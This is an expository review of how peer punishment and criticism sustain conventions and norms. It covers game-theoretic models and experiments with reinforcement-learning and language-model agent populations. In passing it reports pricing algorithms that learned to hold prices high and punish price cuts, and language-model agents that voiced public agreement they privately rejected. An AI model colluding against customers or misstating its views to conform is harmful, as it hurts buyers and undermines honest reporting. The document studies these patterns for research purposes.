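# Peer punishment and criticism as enforcement of conventions among AI agents, and the effect of group size

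## Conventions, norms and sanctions

Peer punishment occurs when ordinary members of a group, without the backing of police or courts, penalize a member that departs from the group's way of acting. Criticism can have a similar effect through words alone. Economists, anthropologists and political scientists have studied both for decades, in villages, fisheries and laboratory games, because they help explain how groups maintain shared ways of acting when nobody is in charge. Computer scientists now study them in groups of artificial agents.

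A language model is a program trained to predict text. A language-model agent is a language model connected to software that gives it a description of its situation, usually with a record of what has happened so far, and carries out the move the model writes. A population is a set of agents that interact. Often they are all copies of one model and differ only in the contents of their memory.

A convention is a regular way of acting that group members follow because others do, although another way could have worked. A norm is a pattern of behaviour that persists because of how group members react to conformity and deviation. A sanction is any reaction by others that encourages or discourages a behaviour, from a rebuke to a fine or exclusion. One practice can be both a convention and a norm, which makes experiments on AI agents easy to misread. In ordinary situations, an agent acts the same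 way whether it is simply following the others, avoiding a penalty, or applying a rule it understands well enough to tell what the group would object to in a new case.

### Why nobody leaves a convention alone

*Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes the philosopher David Lewis's 1969 account of convention as still arguably the received view. Lewis started from coordination problems, in which people gain by fitting their actions together and can do so in more than one way. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road face such a problem. In the table, the first number in each cell is driver A's payoff and the second is driver B's, with 1 for a safe passage and 0 for a collision.

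| | B keeps left | B keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A keeps right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B keeps left, A gets 1 by keeping left and 0 by keeping right. If B keeps right, the numbers swap. An arrangement is a Nash equilibrium if no player can do better by changing their choice alone. It is strict if every player would do worse by changing alone. Left-left and right-right are both strict equilibria, so once a country has settled on one, a driver who switches sides alone does worse. The two have equal payoffs in the table, so which one a country settles on depends on its history.

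Lewis's full definition of a convention requires more than an equilibrium. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), everyone conforms, everyone expects the others to conform, and everyone prefers general conformity provided that at least all but one conform. The same preference would hold for some alternative regularity, and all of this is common knowledge. Lewis later allowed for occasional exceptions. Because each agent prefers general conformity, it cares what others do as well as what it does itself, which gives it a motive to object when another agent deviates.

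Lewis thought that people would object to breaches, and that conventions therefore tend to become norms. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert replied that they need not, because rational agents could keep a Lewisian convention going without ever treating it as a norm or sanctioning anyone. Bicchieri (2006) gives an example in *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of a book on social norms. A trader on a stock exchange floor signals with her fingers how many shares she wants. If she makes up her own signals, she fails to trade, but nobody condemns her. People do blame a reckless driver, because the driver's private rules can harm them as well as the driver. Bicchieri expects conventions whose breach harms bystanders to grow into full norms.

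### A game in which deviation pays

Many of the situations in which groups most need norms do not look like the road at all. The standard laboratory model of them is the public goods game. Each of n players receives an endowment of e tokens and decides how many, c, to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by a factor r and divides it equally among all players, including those who put in nothing. Player i's payoff is the endowment, minus the contribution, plus an equal share of the multiplied pot:

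$$\pi_i = e - c_i + \frac{r}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} c_j$$

The factor r lies between 1 and n, so a contributed token produces more than one token for the group but returns less than one to the player who contributed it.

In a game with four players, 20 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6, every token in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to each player. If all four contribute everything, the pot of 80 becomes 128 and each player ends with 32. If all four keep everything, each ends with 20. The table shows what one player earns, depending on how many of the other three contribute all their tokens.

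| Others who contribute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Player contributes 20** | 8 | 16 | 24 | 32 |
| **Player keeps 20** | 20 | 28 | 36 | 44 |

Keeping the tokens pays 12 more in every column. A player who deserts three contributors rises from 32 to 44 and pushes each of them down to 24. The only equilibrium is the one in which nobody contributes, although all four would be better off if everyone did. (Real people do not behave quite like this. In most experiments they contribute something at first, and contributions then decline over repeated rounds.)

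Bicchieri calls such situations mixed-motive games, since they combine a conflict of interest with a chance of joint gain, and argues that a social norm transforms them into coordination games. Her example is the prisoner's dilemma, which is in effect a two-player public goods game. A narrowly self-interested player most prefers to defect while the other cooperates, followed by mutual cooperation, mutual defection, and cooperating alone. Someone who follows a norm of cooperation ranks mutual cooperation first, mutual defection second, and the outcomes where only one player cooperates below both. The resulting game has two stable outcomes, like choosing which side of the road to drive on, except that one of them is better for everyone.

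Sanctions are one way to bring about this change. Suppose that each contributor in the four-player game fines each non-contributor 5 tokens. Keeping everything now earns 20, 23, 26 or 29 tokens as the number of other contributors rises from zero to three, while contributing still earns 8, 16, 24 or 32. The game now has two equilibria, one in which everyone contributes and one in which nobody does. A player earns more by contributing only if all three others contribute, because fines from two players total 10 tokens, less than the 12 gained by keeping everything. This calculation leaves out the cost of imposing a fine, which in real groups gives each contributor a reason to let somebody else do it.

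In Bicchieri's general account of norms, sanctions are not essential. A person prefers to follow a norm if she knows the rule, expects enough others to follow it, and believes that enough others think she ought to. Some people must also believe that those others may sanction them. Others accept the expectation as reasonable and comply without any threat, like a traveller who tips at a roadside diner she will never visit again. This difference matters in practice because people who comply only out of fear of sanctions stop when no one is watching.

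### Three tests for a norm

Bicchieri's definition depends on beliefs and preferences, and it is unclear which of these, if any, a language model has. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) proposes leaving that question open and defining norms by behaviour. It argues that researchers who look only for human psychology in machines will find norms only where human and machine minds overlap, and that this overlap may be small or empty.

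The idea comes from the study of animals, where researchers could not agree on what mental capacities norms require. *In search of animal normativity* (Westra, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2024) therefore looks for patterns that a community "socially maintains", meaning that individuals stick to them because of how others react to conformity and non-conformity. Explicit criticism, gossip and the withdrawal of cooperation all count as punishment, and praise or inclusion counts as reward. The reaction need not be deliberate. If bystanders keep away from an individual because its odd behaviour confuses them, that also puts it at a disadvantage.

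Anagnou and Salge set out conditions for social maintenance that an experimenter can check. Agents must be able to influence one another, each must have something at stake, and they must be able to affect one another's stakes. They count an agent as having a stake in something if it changes its behaviour when that thing is threatened. They also require a norm to be one of several patterns that similar groups could have reached. They cite survey data from more than 300 Indian villages, where nearly everyone within a village shared crops between landowner and labourer on the same terms, but the terms differed between villages with similar soil and rainfall. The risk of a failed harvest helps explain why people share crops, but it does not determine the shares.

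The definition yields three tests:

1. Does variation in the behaviour fall across the population? If it does not, there is no pattern to explain.
2. Does the pattern vanish when agents lose the means to affect one another's stakes? If it persists, one has to ask whether the same community maintained it at some earlier time, since people keep to some norms long after enforcement has stopped. If the community never did, the pattern is not a norm.
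3. Do repeated runs under similar conditions settle on different patterns? An alternative that would be stable, but that no run ever reaches, does not count.

Animals drinking at a water hole pass the first test but fail the second. In a dry landscape with one source of water, every animal drinks there, so their behavior is regular. But a solitary animal that had never met another would go to the same place. Anagnou and Salge call this environmental scaffolding, meaning that the surroundings produce the pattern and the animals' reactions to one another add nothing.

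High-frequency trading gets further, but fails the third test. Trading firms compete to respond to price changes milliseconds before their rivals, because the fastest firm takes the profit. Between Chicago and New York, a dedicated fibre-optic cable cut the round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13, and microwave links soon made the cable obsolete by cutting it to 8.5. The race passes the second test because the firms affect one another's profits and none would pay for speed without competitors. It fails the third because every market that trades continuously moves towards the fastest speed the technology allows, and none settles at a slower pace. The first firm to invest would undo any restraint, and the others have no way to sanction it, like a group in the four-player game that never acquired the fines. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, call it "a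 prisoner's dilemma built directly into the market design", and propose to end it with frequent auctions that handle orders in batches, so that a tiny lead in time is worth little.

Unlike the trading firms, pricing algorithms pass the tests for a norm. In an experiment by Calvano and colleagues (2020) that Anagnou and Salge discuss, learning algorithms set prices repeatedly in a simulated market. They learned to hold prices above the competitive level and to punish a price cut with a temporary price war. Across 1,000 runs with identical parameters, different groups of algorithms settled on different prices. This norm is bad for customers, but the definition doesn't require a norm to be good. As evidence on the second test, Anagnou and Salge offer the price wars, not a run in which the algorithms lost the ability to retaliate.

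Bicchieri had objected to purely behavioural definitions twenty years earlier, partly because they cannot distinguish a shared standard of fairness from the common habit of brushing one's teeth in the morning. The second test deals with that objection, since people would go on brushing if nobody could react. But tests of this kind can miss a norm that agents obey by avoiding the situations where it applies, as her other example shows. The Ik, starving hunter-gatherers whom the anthropologist Colin Turnbull described, mended their roofs at night and hunted in secret so that no one could offer help they would have to repay or ask for a share of the catch. The norm of reciprocity shaped much of what they did, yet an observer who counted acts of sharing would have found almost none. This is a real limitation when the tests are applied to AI agents, though probably an acceptable one while their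 inner workings remain so poorly understood.

### What agreement in the naming game shows

Much of the evidence on conventions among AI agents comes from the naming game. The classic version models how a shared vocabulary can arise. The computer repeatedly picks two agents at random, a speaker and a hearer. The speaker picks a word for an object from its own list, or invents one if the list is empty. If the hearer already has the word, both agents delete every other word they hold. If not, the hearer adds it. The group converges on one word even though no agent sees the whole group.

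Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, adapted the game for language models. In their main set-up, two agents from a population of 24 meet at random and each picks a letter from a pool of ten. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent sees its last five encounters and is told to maximise its own points. The prompt does not mention a population. With three of the four models tested, the whole population shared one letter by about the fifteenth round, and the winning letter differed between runs.

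This is a norm by Anagnou and Salge's criteria, at least in populations small enough for different runs to end differently. They add that the experimenter supplied the stake by writing the points into the prompt. A second reason for caution is that the agents do not control the punishment. The prompt tells players that a mismatch means they will "both be PUNISHED", but the scoring rule takes the points, and it takes them from both players. When an agent that keeps to the common letter meets one that deviates, each loses 50 points, and the first agent can neither increase the deviator's loss nor prevent it.

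The convention still holds because, as Lewis argued, an agent that deviates alone does worse even if no other agent reacts. In a group of 24, a lone deviator mismatches in every encounter, while each of the others mismatches only when it meets the deviator, which is one time in 23.

The agents' behaviour from one encounter to the next also looks like following others. In a version with only two names, agents built on one of the Llama models repeated their name 99.4 per cent of the time after a match and switched to their partner's name 97.3 per cent of the time after a mismatch. An agent that switches this readily is not pressing its partner to conform. The points may not have been needed either, since Ashery and colleagues cite earlier simulations in which language models reached consensus without any incentive, although only in groups of limited size. Anagnou and Salge infer from the rules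 of the game that it passes their second test, but they do not report a run without payoffs.

Ashery and colleagues observed that agents sometimes accepted a loss in order to lower their partner's score. They attributed this to models treating the partner as an opponent, and did not link it to the partner's use of an unusual name. To observe punishment of deviation, an experimenter has to let agents lower a partner's payoff in a separate move after seeing the partner's choice, and then check whether they do so more often to deviators than to others.

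## Why punishment by peers can hold almost any behaviour in place

A lone deviator in the naming game loses points whether or not anyone objects. In the four-player public goods game it gains 12 tokens, so a norm of contributing lasts only if the other players take away at least as much. Whether they do depends on four quantities. Let k be the number of punishing peers, the group members who are ready to sanction a given deviator. Let p be the chance that each of them notices the deviation and acts on it, s the harm that one sanction does, and b what the deviator gains over the best option the norm permits. On average k × p peers will act, and each will take away s. An agent that compares averages complies when

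$$k \times p \times s \ge b$$

Suppose an agent gains 6 points by deviating, each peer has an even chance of noticing and sanctioning it, and each sanction takes away 3 points. Each peer then adds 1.5 points to the expected penalty. With three peers the expected penalty is 4.5, so the agent still gains by deviating. With four it is 6, which cancels the gain, and the condition counts a tie as compliance. If the four act independently, a deviator will escape all of them one time in sixteen, but will sometimes lose 9 or 12 points. The fines in the public goods game follow the same arithmetic, with p = 1, s = 5 and b = 12.

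This simplified condition assumes that penalties add up, that the agent is indifferent to risk, and that it roughly knows k, p and s, which it usually has to learn from experience. But the condition contains no term for the behaviour itself. The same four peers can make an agent contribute to a common pot or throw away part of its own harvest, as long as breaking the rule would gain it no more than 6 points.

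### The argument for "anything else"

The condition takes the punishing peers for granted. Boyd and Richerson (1992), in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, asked whether such peers would last in a population where punishing is costly and successful behaviour spreads. They showed that they can, given four premises:

1. Members can aim a penalty at one individual. In earlier models they could respond to a cheat only by withdrawing their own cooperation, which also hurt everyone who had cooperated.
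2. The penalties that a deviator can expect outweigh what it saves by deviating. This is the compliance condition again.
3. Nearly all members follow a strategy that Boyd and Richerson call moralistic. They comply, they punish those who don't, and they punish those who fail to punish.
4. Strategies that earn more become more common, through natural selection or imitation.

In a group made up almost entirely of moralists, a newcomer that deviates loses more from being punished than it saves by not complying. A newcomer that complies but never punishes is punished too, and if the penalties exceed what it saves by not punishing, neither kind can spread. None of this depends on the behaviour benefiting anybody, so it applies equally to cooperation and to pointless or harmful customs. Anagnou and Salge base their third test on this result. If punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour, which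 one a group enforces depends on its history, and similar groups will enforce different customs.

The argument depends heavily on deviation being rare. Say that each act of punishment costs the punisher 2 points. In a group with ten deviators per round, a member who punishes them all pays 20 points a round. If someone deviates only once in a hundred rounds, the same readiness to punish costs 0.02 points a round, and a small penalty for shirking is enough to keep members willing. (This counts only the sanctions. A member who has to keep watch pays for that even when there is nothing to see.)

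The argument explains why an enforced behaviour persists, but explains much less about how enforcement begins. A lone moralist among deviators would bear the burden of punishing everyone. Punishment can begin to spread if the punisher gains more from its own share of the resulting cooperation than it loses by punishing, but Henrich and Boyd (2001) point out that punishment then never becomes more than modestly common.

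### Who pays for the punishing

The main objection is that members can comply but leave the punishing to others. Henrich and Boyd describe punishers as providing a public good. Anyone who contributes to the common pot but never fines a defector enjoys the same social order at less cost, which is called second-order free-riding. In the example with b at 6, suppose ten peers are ready to punish, although four are enough. Six of them can stop, one after another, and save the cost of punishing without changing the deviator's behaviour. When a seventh stops, the expected penalty drops to 4.5 and the norm fails.

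The standard solution when members fail to punish deviators is a metanorm, a norm of punishing those members too. But someone must then punish those who neglect the metanorm, and so on without end. Boyd and Richerson's moralists avoid this regress by following a single strategy of punishing anyone who shirks at any level. This assumes that members who punish cheats will also punish lenient bystanders, which is a strong assumption about any agent.

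Henrich and Boyd offer a different solution. Each further level of punishment is used less often than the one below it, so the difference in earnings between those who punish at that level and those who don't shrinks towards zero. At some level, even a slight tendency to copy the majority outweighs that difference. Punishment then becomes stable at that level and supports the levels beneath. On this account, punishment may persist because people copy the majority even when no one would punish them for doing otherwise.

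### Axelrod's simulation

The political scientist Robert Axelrod tested metanorms in a computer simulation in 1986. Galan and Izquierdo (2005) rebuilt the simulation and describe it in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*. Twenty agents take turns getting an opportunity to defect. At each opportunity, the agent knows the chance that any given other agent will see it defect, which is drawn at random between 0 and 1. An agent's strategy consists of two traits, boldness and vengefulness, which both start at random values between 0 and 1. Boldness is the level of risk the agent accepts, so it defects if its boldness is higher than the chance of being seen. Vengefulness is the probability that it punishes a defection it has seen.

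| Event | Effect on payoffs |
|---|---|
| An agent defects | +3 for the defector, −1 for each of the other 19 |
| A witness punishes the defector | −9 for the defector, −2 for the witness |
| In the metanorm version, another agent punishes a witness who let the defector off | −9 for the lenient witness, −2 for the agent that punishes it |

After four rounds the program replaces the population. Agents that scored at least one standard deviation above the average leave two copies, those at least one standard deviation below leave none, and the rest leave one. Small random mutations keep the traits varied.

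A defector gains 3 points but loses 171 if all 19 other agents see the defection and punish it. If agents punish every defection they see, defecting produces a net gain on average only when each of the others has less than about a 2 per cent chance of seeing it.

Axelrod ran each version five times, for 100 generations. Without the metanorm, the results varied. According to *Analysis of Norms Game in networked societies*, two of the five runs ended with boldness near its maximum and vengefulness near zero. Boldness fell at first because defectors met many vengeful agents. Vengefulness then declined because vengeful agents lost points by punishing others. Once vengefulness was rare, boldness returned and the norm collapsed. With the metanorm, all five runs ended with the norm in place. Axelrod concluded that metanorms can prevent defection if the starting conditions are favourable enough.

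Galan and Izquierdo ran the same model 1,000 times for up to a million generations, which was not feasible with the computers of 1986. They confirmed that the norm almost always collapses without a metanorm. With a metanorm, the norm was nearly always in place after 100 generations, as Axelrod had found, but it usually collapsed later in the runs.

This happens because, once the norm has made boldness very low, the few remaining defections are ones that hardly anyone could see. In this model, the chance that others see a witness look away is the same as the chance that they saw the defection. A witness who looks away saves 2 points and risks losing 9 to each of 18 others. Even if everyone is fully vengeful, looking away is the better choice on average whenever the chance of being seen is below about 1.2 per cent. Lenient agents then do slightly better, vengefulness declines, and leniency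 becomes safer still. When nobody defects, vengefulness doesn't affect anyone's score, so it can drift downwards by chance until the next defector goes unpunished. This is a problem for Boyd and Richerson's argument too, at least where enforcement is as hard to observe as deviation, because the rare deviation that keeps punishers' losses small also makes it hard to tell who would still punish.

A norm may last longer if people keep breaking it. When Galan and Izquierdo raised the reward for defecting from 3 points to 10, the norm held in almost all runs. Agents defected even when the risk of being seen was somewhat higher, so witnesses who didn't punish defections were caught more often and vengefulness stayed high.

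Other changes to the model made the norm collapse sooner. In the original model, an agent could lose up to 3,078 points in one round for failing to punish. This hardly resembles ordinary life, where people may complain about a colleague who arrives late but seldom about those who let it pass. When Galan and Izquierdo divided by ten the points that both agents lose when one punishes the other for not punishing, the norm collapsed quickly and stayed collapsed. The norm also collapsed sooner with a lower mutation rate, and with a reproduction rule that repeatedly picks two agents at random and copies the one with the higher score.

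Replications also disagree about Axelrod's use of a single trait for both kinds of punishment, which made an agent that readily punished defectors equally ready to punish lenient witnesses. *Analysis of Norms Game in networked societies* reports that if the two can vary separately, the willingness to punish lenient witnesses falls to a minimum. *The evolution of metanorms*, a replication that generally supports Axelrod, found no need for the link. Galan and Izquierdo expect the norm to fail in the long run without it, because agents that follow the norm but skip the costs of enforcing it will outscore the rest. Their reasoning is hard to fault. It describes second-order free-riding again, this time in punishing lenient witnesses. Metanorms can clearly delay the collapse of a norm, but whether they prevent it depends on details that a modeller might well have chosen differently.

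*Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language* (Horiguchi, Yoshida and Ikegami, 2024) was an early attempt to repeat the exercise with language models and is now mainly of historical interest. Seven GPT-4 agents took a test on which they could cheat to gain about 30 extra points. The program announced who had cheated, and the agents then talked in turn. Any agent could give up 20 points to take 90 from another. The prompt gave each agent's boldness and vengefulness as scores out of seven.

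Among agents with high scores on both, almost everyone cheated in two runs out of ten, and those who punished a cheat were attacked because others judged that they were disrupting order. Horiguchi and colleagues call this a kind of metanorm. It works in the opposite direction from Axelrod's, which penalises leniency, and is closer to a small case of punishment sustaining "anything else", since the group enforced what most of its members were doing. Two runs with agents instructed to be vengeful cannot establish much. Later work gives little reason to expect language models to use punishment as people do. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), costly punishment lowered contributions in four of nine models. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), agents that designed their own rules never proposed costly punishment in 30 runs, and left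 penalties to an overseer or to the system.

### Norms that most members reject

If punishment can stabilise any behaviour, it should be able to stabilise a norm that nearly everyone in the group dislikes. Boyd and Richerson's argument implies that a group could keep such a norm, but not that it would ever adopt one. *The Emperor's Dilemma* (Centola, Willer and Macy, 2005) models how it might. The title refers to Hans Christian Andersen's story of citizens who admire an emperor's non-existent clothes for fear of seeming stupid. Social psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group privately reject a norm but assume that most others accept it. In a 1993 study, for example, American students were less comfortable with campus drinking than they believed their fellow students were.

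Fear of sanctions explains why people comply with a norm they dislike, but it is harder to see why they would press others to comply. One possibility is that hardly anyone would, and nobody knows it. Such a norm is fragile, and in "The Emperor's New Clothes" a single laughing child is enough to end it. Centola and colleagues explore another possibility, which would make the norm sturdier, that people enforce it to seem sincere. True believers despise those who go along merely to fit in, so people who comply without conviction worry about exposure, and criticising someone else is an easy way to look genuine. In witch hunts, for example, an accused person could escape only by accusing others.

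In the model, 1,000 agents sit on a grid and each observes its eight neighbours. A handful are true believers, who always comply. The rest oppose the norm, with conviction between 0 and 0.38. The pressure on an agent is the share of its neighbours who enforce the norm minus the share who press others to break it. An opponent complies when the pressure exceeds its conviction. Enforcing is more of a burden than complying, so an opponent starts to enforce the norm only when the pressure exceeds its conviction by more than 0.125, or one neighbour in eight. A believer enforces only while more than an eighth of its neighbours deviate. At the start, everyone acts on their private belief and nobody enforces anything.

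If three neighbouring believers surrounded by opponents all begin to enforce the norm, an opponent who borders all three feels a pressure of three eighths, or 0.375. This is enough to turn it into an enforcer if its conviction is below 0.25, as it is for about two thirds of opponents. Each new enforcer adds to the pressure on agents further out, who give way in turn. Once everyone nearby complies, the believers have no reason to enforce and stop, but by then the opponents are enforcing the norm on one another even though none of them wants it.

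Five believers in a cluster could set off a cascade of this kind through the whole population, but five scattered at random could not, because no opponent had enough of them nearby. Five were also too few in a population where everyone observed everyone else, because they produced a pressure of about 0.005, far below what it takes to make anyone enforce. Believers there had to make up about a third of the population before they had much effect. Universal enforcement would still be stable in that population if it ever came about, even with no believers. It would not count as a real alternative by Anagnou and Salge's third test, since groups that start from ordinary conditions never reach it. The "anything else" clause is therefore accurate about which behaviours can last once established, but considerably less accurate about which ones will arise.

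Having more believers does not always make a cascade more likely. When believers are numerous, they mostly see one another complying and become less eager to enforce the norm. Centola and colleagues found conditions in which five believers started a cascade but 500 did not. Adding ties between distant parts of the grid also made cascades less likely, although such ties help to spread news and diseases. Five opponents of the norm, as stubborn as the believers, could not stop a cascade when added to the same population.

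This shows only that the process is possible. The model assumes a wish to appear sincere, and there are no human data to check the simulation against. Centola and colleagues concede that a critic could call their model a fairy tale, like Andersen's.

In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, YS (2026) looked for pluralistic ignorance in groups of 20 language-model agents. Each group discussed a proposal, such as a neighbourhood ban on petrol leaf blowers. YS prompted sixteen agents with private reasons to oppose the proposal and the other four with reasons to support it. YS also told the opponents that others seemed to be in favour, and asked them to share their thoughts while fitting in. The agents first answered a private question to confirm their views, then held two rounds of open discussion with eight speakers in each. YS ran 100 such scenarios with each of eight models, on subjects from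 drinking to workplace rules.

The opponents conformed in public between 64 per cent of the time (with GPT-4o-mini) and 94 per cent (with Kimi-K2.7). When the prompts left out the remark about other people's views and the request to fit in, the range was still 52 to 92 per cent. YS concludes that the conformity comes from the interaction and not from the instructions. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because the shortened prompts apparently still described who backed the proposal, and GPT-5.4, which wrote 90 of the 100 scenarios, was told to give dissent bad social consequences.

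The measure also uses a loose definition of conformity. A program scored each statement by its keywords and counted neutral remarks as conforming, so an opponent who said something polite and noncommittal was recorded as a conformist. Human raters agreed with the program in 82 per cent of the scenarios they checked, and found more conformity than it did. The count is therefore probably sound, but it measures the absence of open opposition, which is much weaker than support.

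No agent in the study could impose a penalty, and YS did not measure whether private opponents criticised those who spoke out. The results bear on the part of Centola and colleagues' model in which people comply with what they reject, but do not test the part in which they enforce it. They also do not show whether agents complied to follow the others or to avoid disapproval they expected.

In the last part of the experiment, a new speaker confessed to serious concerns and asked whether anyone else shared them. YS counted a cascade when open opposition then rose by more than 30 percentage points. This happened in 48 per cent of scenarios with GPT-4o, in 26 per cent or fewer with each of the other models, and never with Kimi-K2.7. When asked privately after the discussion how many members opposed the proposal, agents on three of the models underestimated the opposition, giving average estimates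 of 66, 49 and 42 per cent when the true figure was 80.

In human groups, telling people what the others really think has often changed behaviour quickly. YS tried this on four models by having the new speaker announce that an anonymous poll had found 80 per cent opposed. With one of the Llama models, cascades rose from 9 per cent of scenarios to 36 per cent with the poll, and to 47 per cent with a vaguer hint that several people had private doubts. With GPT-4o, the poll was less effective than the original plea. Kimi-K2.7 still produced no cascades in 100 scenarios. Its agents may not have believed the poll. If they did, they were not staying quiet because they misjudged what the group thought, and they were more likely following the tone of the conversation than protecting themselves from anything the other agents might do.

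## How an agent learns which behaviour is being punished

The compliance condition k × p × s ≥ b assumes that an agent knows which of its acts is being punished, but often it has to guess. Suppose a player in the four-player public goods game contributes only 5 of its 20 tokens, sends the others a rude message, and then loses 15 tokens in fines. If it thinks the message caused the fines, it will become more polite but go on contributing 5, even though the fines exceeded what it gained by holding back.

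In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell call the ability to avoid this mistake normative competence. They define it as detecting sanctions, attributing them to specific behaviours, and adjusting future actions. Attribution is usually the hardest step. Researchers first studied attribution in reinforcement-learning agents, which start knowing nothing and learn by trial and error to earn more reward, and later in language models, which already know many human norms.

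### Poisonous berries and pointless taboos

In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues placed eight agents in a small two-dimensional world full of berries. They published a fuller version in 2022 as *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*. Each agent is a separate neural network that sees only the pixels around it and begins by moving at random. The berries come in 24 colours, one of them poisonous. The poison takes effect 100 time steps after an agent eats the berry, and from then on other berries are worth less to it.

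By that time the agent has eaten many other berries, and nothing it can see tells it that it is poisoned. Working out which earlier action caused a later gain or loss is known as the credit assignment problem. It was too hard for these agents, which never learned to avoid the poison by themselves. (The training procedure also cut their experience into stretches of 100 steps, as long as the delay, which can't have helped.)

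Köster and colleagues then made the poisonous berry taboo. An agent that ate one looked a different colour to the other agents, but not to itself. Any agent could fire a beam at another, and it received a reward for hitting one that had changed colour.

| Event | Effect on points |
|---|---|
| An agent eats a berry | +4, or +1 once the poison has taken effect |
| An agent hits an unmarked agent | −20 for the shooter, −35 for the target |
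| An agent hits a marked agent | +15 for the shooter, −35 for the target, and the mark disappears |

The penalty could now arrive soon after the offence. Agents learned to avoid the poison, and after the early stages of training these groups earned more than groups without a taboo, even after subtracting the points agents lost by punishing. Agents always had an incentive to comply. Other berries were plentiful, so eating a forbidden one gained an agent at most 4 points, and a 35-point penalty outweighs that even at a 12 per cent chance of being hit. But both the agents that punished and those they hit needed time to learn.

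In a third condition, a harmless berry was taboo as well. For a while in the middle of training, groups with this extra taboo earned more than groups with only the useful one, even though enforcing it protected nobody and each punishment of a marked agent reduced the group's total score by 20 points.

Late in training, agents in groups with two taboos ate fewer forbidden berries in total than agents in groups with one, although twice as many kinds were forbidden. The order in which agents learned explains why. They first stopped firing at unmarked agents, then became better at hunting marked ones, and started leaving the taboo berries alone only after punishment had become effective. A second taboo produced more violators, so agents got more practice at punishing. Agents have to learn to avoid each colour of berry separately, but chasing and hitting a marked agent takes the same skill whichever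 berry it ate. The extra practice therefore improved enforcement of both taboos, which made both easier to learn.

The extra taboo raised earnings only temporarily. Köster and colleagues divided training into ten periods and found a significant advantage in the fourth, fifth and sixth. After correcting for ten comparisons, only the fourth and fifth remained significant. In the 2020 version, they also varied the number of players, the number of berry colours and the delay before the poison took effect. The extra taboo tended to help more when the poison was harder to trace, but the pattern was uneven.

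The researchers also took agents out of training and put each one alone in a room with a single object. Agents trained under a taboo tended to avoid the forbidden berry, although no one was there to punish them. During training, a punisher could always arrive from outside an agent's field of view, so agents did better to avoid that colour even when they saw no one. They had learned a reluctance towards one colour of berry rather than the rule itself. Faced with a new taboo, they would already know how to punish others for breaking it but would have to learn from scratch to comply.

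The experiment leaves out two of the harder problems. Agents gained by punishing violators, so none had a reason to leave punishment to others. The program also set the taboo and marked every violator without error, so agents never had to work out what their group disapproved of.

### Learning from penalties on others

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) removed the fixed list of taboos in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*. In their model, an act counts as a transgression only if the group has tended to punish acts like it. Each agent has a classifier, a neural network that predicts from an image of another agent whether the group would punish that agent. The classifier learns from every occasion when any agent was close enough to hit another with its beam, counting a shot as disapproval and the lack of one as approval. All agents receive the full record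 of these events, as if through gossip or a shared database.

The agent also gets an internal reward, Ω, for punishing as the group does. If q is the classifier's estimate of the probability of disapproval, then

$$\Omega = \begin{cases} +\alpha & \text{if the agent punishes and } q \ge 0.5 \\ -\beta & \text{if the agent punishes and } q < 0.5 \\ 0 & \text{if the agent does not punish} \end{cases}$$

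In the main experiments β was twice α, so a punishment out of line with the group lowered an agent's reward by twice as much as one in line with the group raised it. The agents' motive to punish is therefore an assumption of the model, much like the tendency to copy the majority in Henrich and Boyd's model.

In one of the two games, sixteen agents share a field of red, green and blue berries and can replant any patch in another colour. The more of the field a colour occupies, the faster it grows, so the group does best by settling on one colour. Half the agents get double reward from red berries and the other half from green. Planting takes time that an agent could spend eating, so each agent has an incentive to leave it to others. Agents take on the colour of the berry they last planted and can turn grey when they eat, so free-riders are fairly easy to spot.

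With the classifier, the leading colour filled more than half the field on average and groups earned more. These groups didn't punish noticeably more often than groups without it, but they differed in whom they punished.

Early in training, agents fired more or less at random, or to drive a rival away from a berry. If this produced a slight pattern by chance, the classifiers learned it, agents were rewarded for punishing in line with it, and the pattern grew stronger. Vinitsky and colleagues call this a bandwagon effect. It led some groups to settle on blue, even though every member preferred one of the alternatives. This fits Boyd and Richerson's argument that punishment can sustain cooperation "or anything else", here among agents that had learned their norm from scratch.

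A second game, about cleaning up pollution, included two variations. In one, agents that learned only from sanctions they had witnessed earned less than agents with the full public record, but more than agents without a classifier. In the other, the program let the classifiers keep learning instead of freezing them at an early stage as it normally did, and earnings rose sharply and then fell.

Vinitsky and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the fall. Stray shots at cooperative agents may have trained the classifiers to label cooperation as punished behaviour. Or, once agents had given up a punished behaviour, the classifiers may have received no more examples of it and stopped recognising it as punished. If the second explanation is right, the problem resembles one that Galan and Izquierdo found in Axelrod's model, where a successful norm removes the violations that sustain enforcement.

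Agents may not have a complete public record of sanctions to learn from. Sarkar, Muresanu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Normative Modules* that real sanctions are often private and may be too sparse to train a classifier on. They had language-model agents use an easier source of information, institutions that announce which acts deserve punishment. In a fruit-harvesting game, agents with a component for identifying which institution their programmed peers actually followed did so faster than agents without one. Many groups have no such institution, so a newcomer can learn only from its peers' reactions.

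### A newcomer and a hidden rule

A language model may behave well in a group only because its training text contained the group's norms. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, avoided this by using 48 arbitrary rules that a model is unlikely to have seen as norms before. Some require a symbol or an emoji in every message, while others limit message length or fix how often a particular word appears. Ten involve invented words. For example, one requires every message to begin with "gramblix".

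Three agents debate 50 difficult multiple-choice questions. Two of them, both running GPT-5 nano, know the rule and follow it. The third, a newcomer running the small model Gemma 3 4B, knows nothing about it. On each question, the agents answer, read one another's reasoning and revise their answers over several rounds. The newcomer receives its peers' reasoning if its latest message obeys the rule, and the words "No response" if it doesn't. It mostly watches the peers at first and takes part more with each question.

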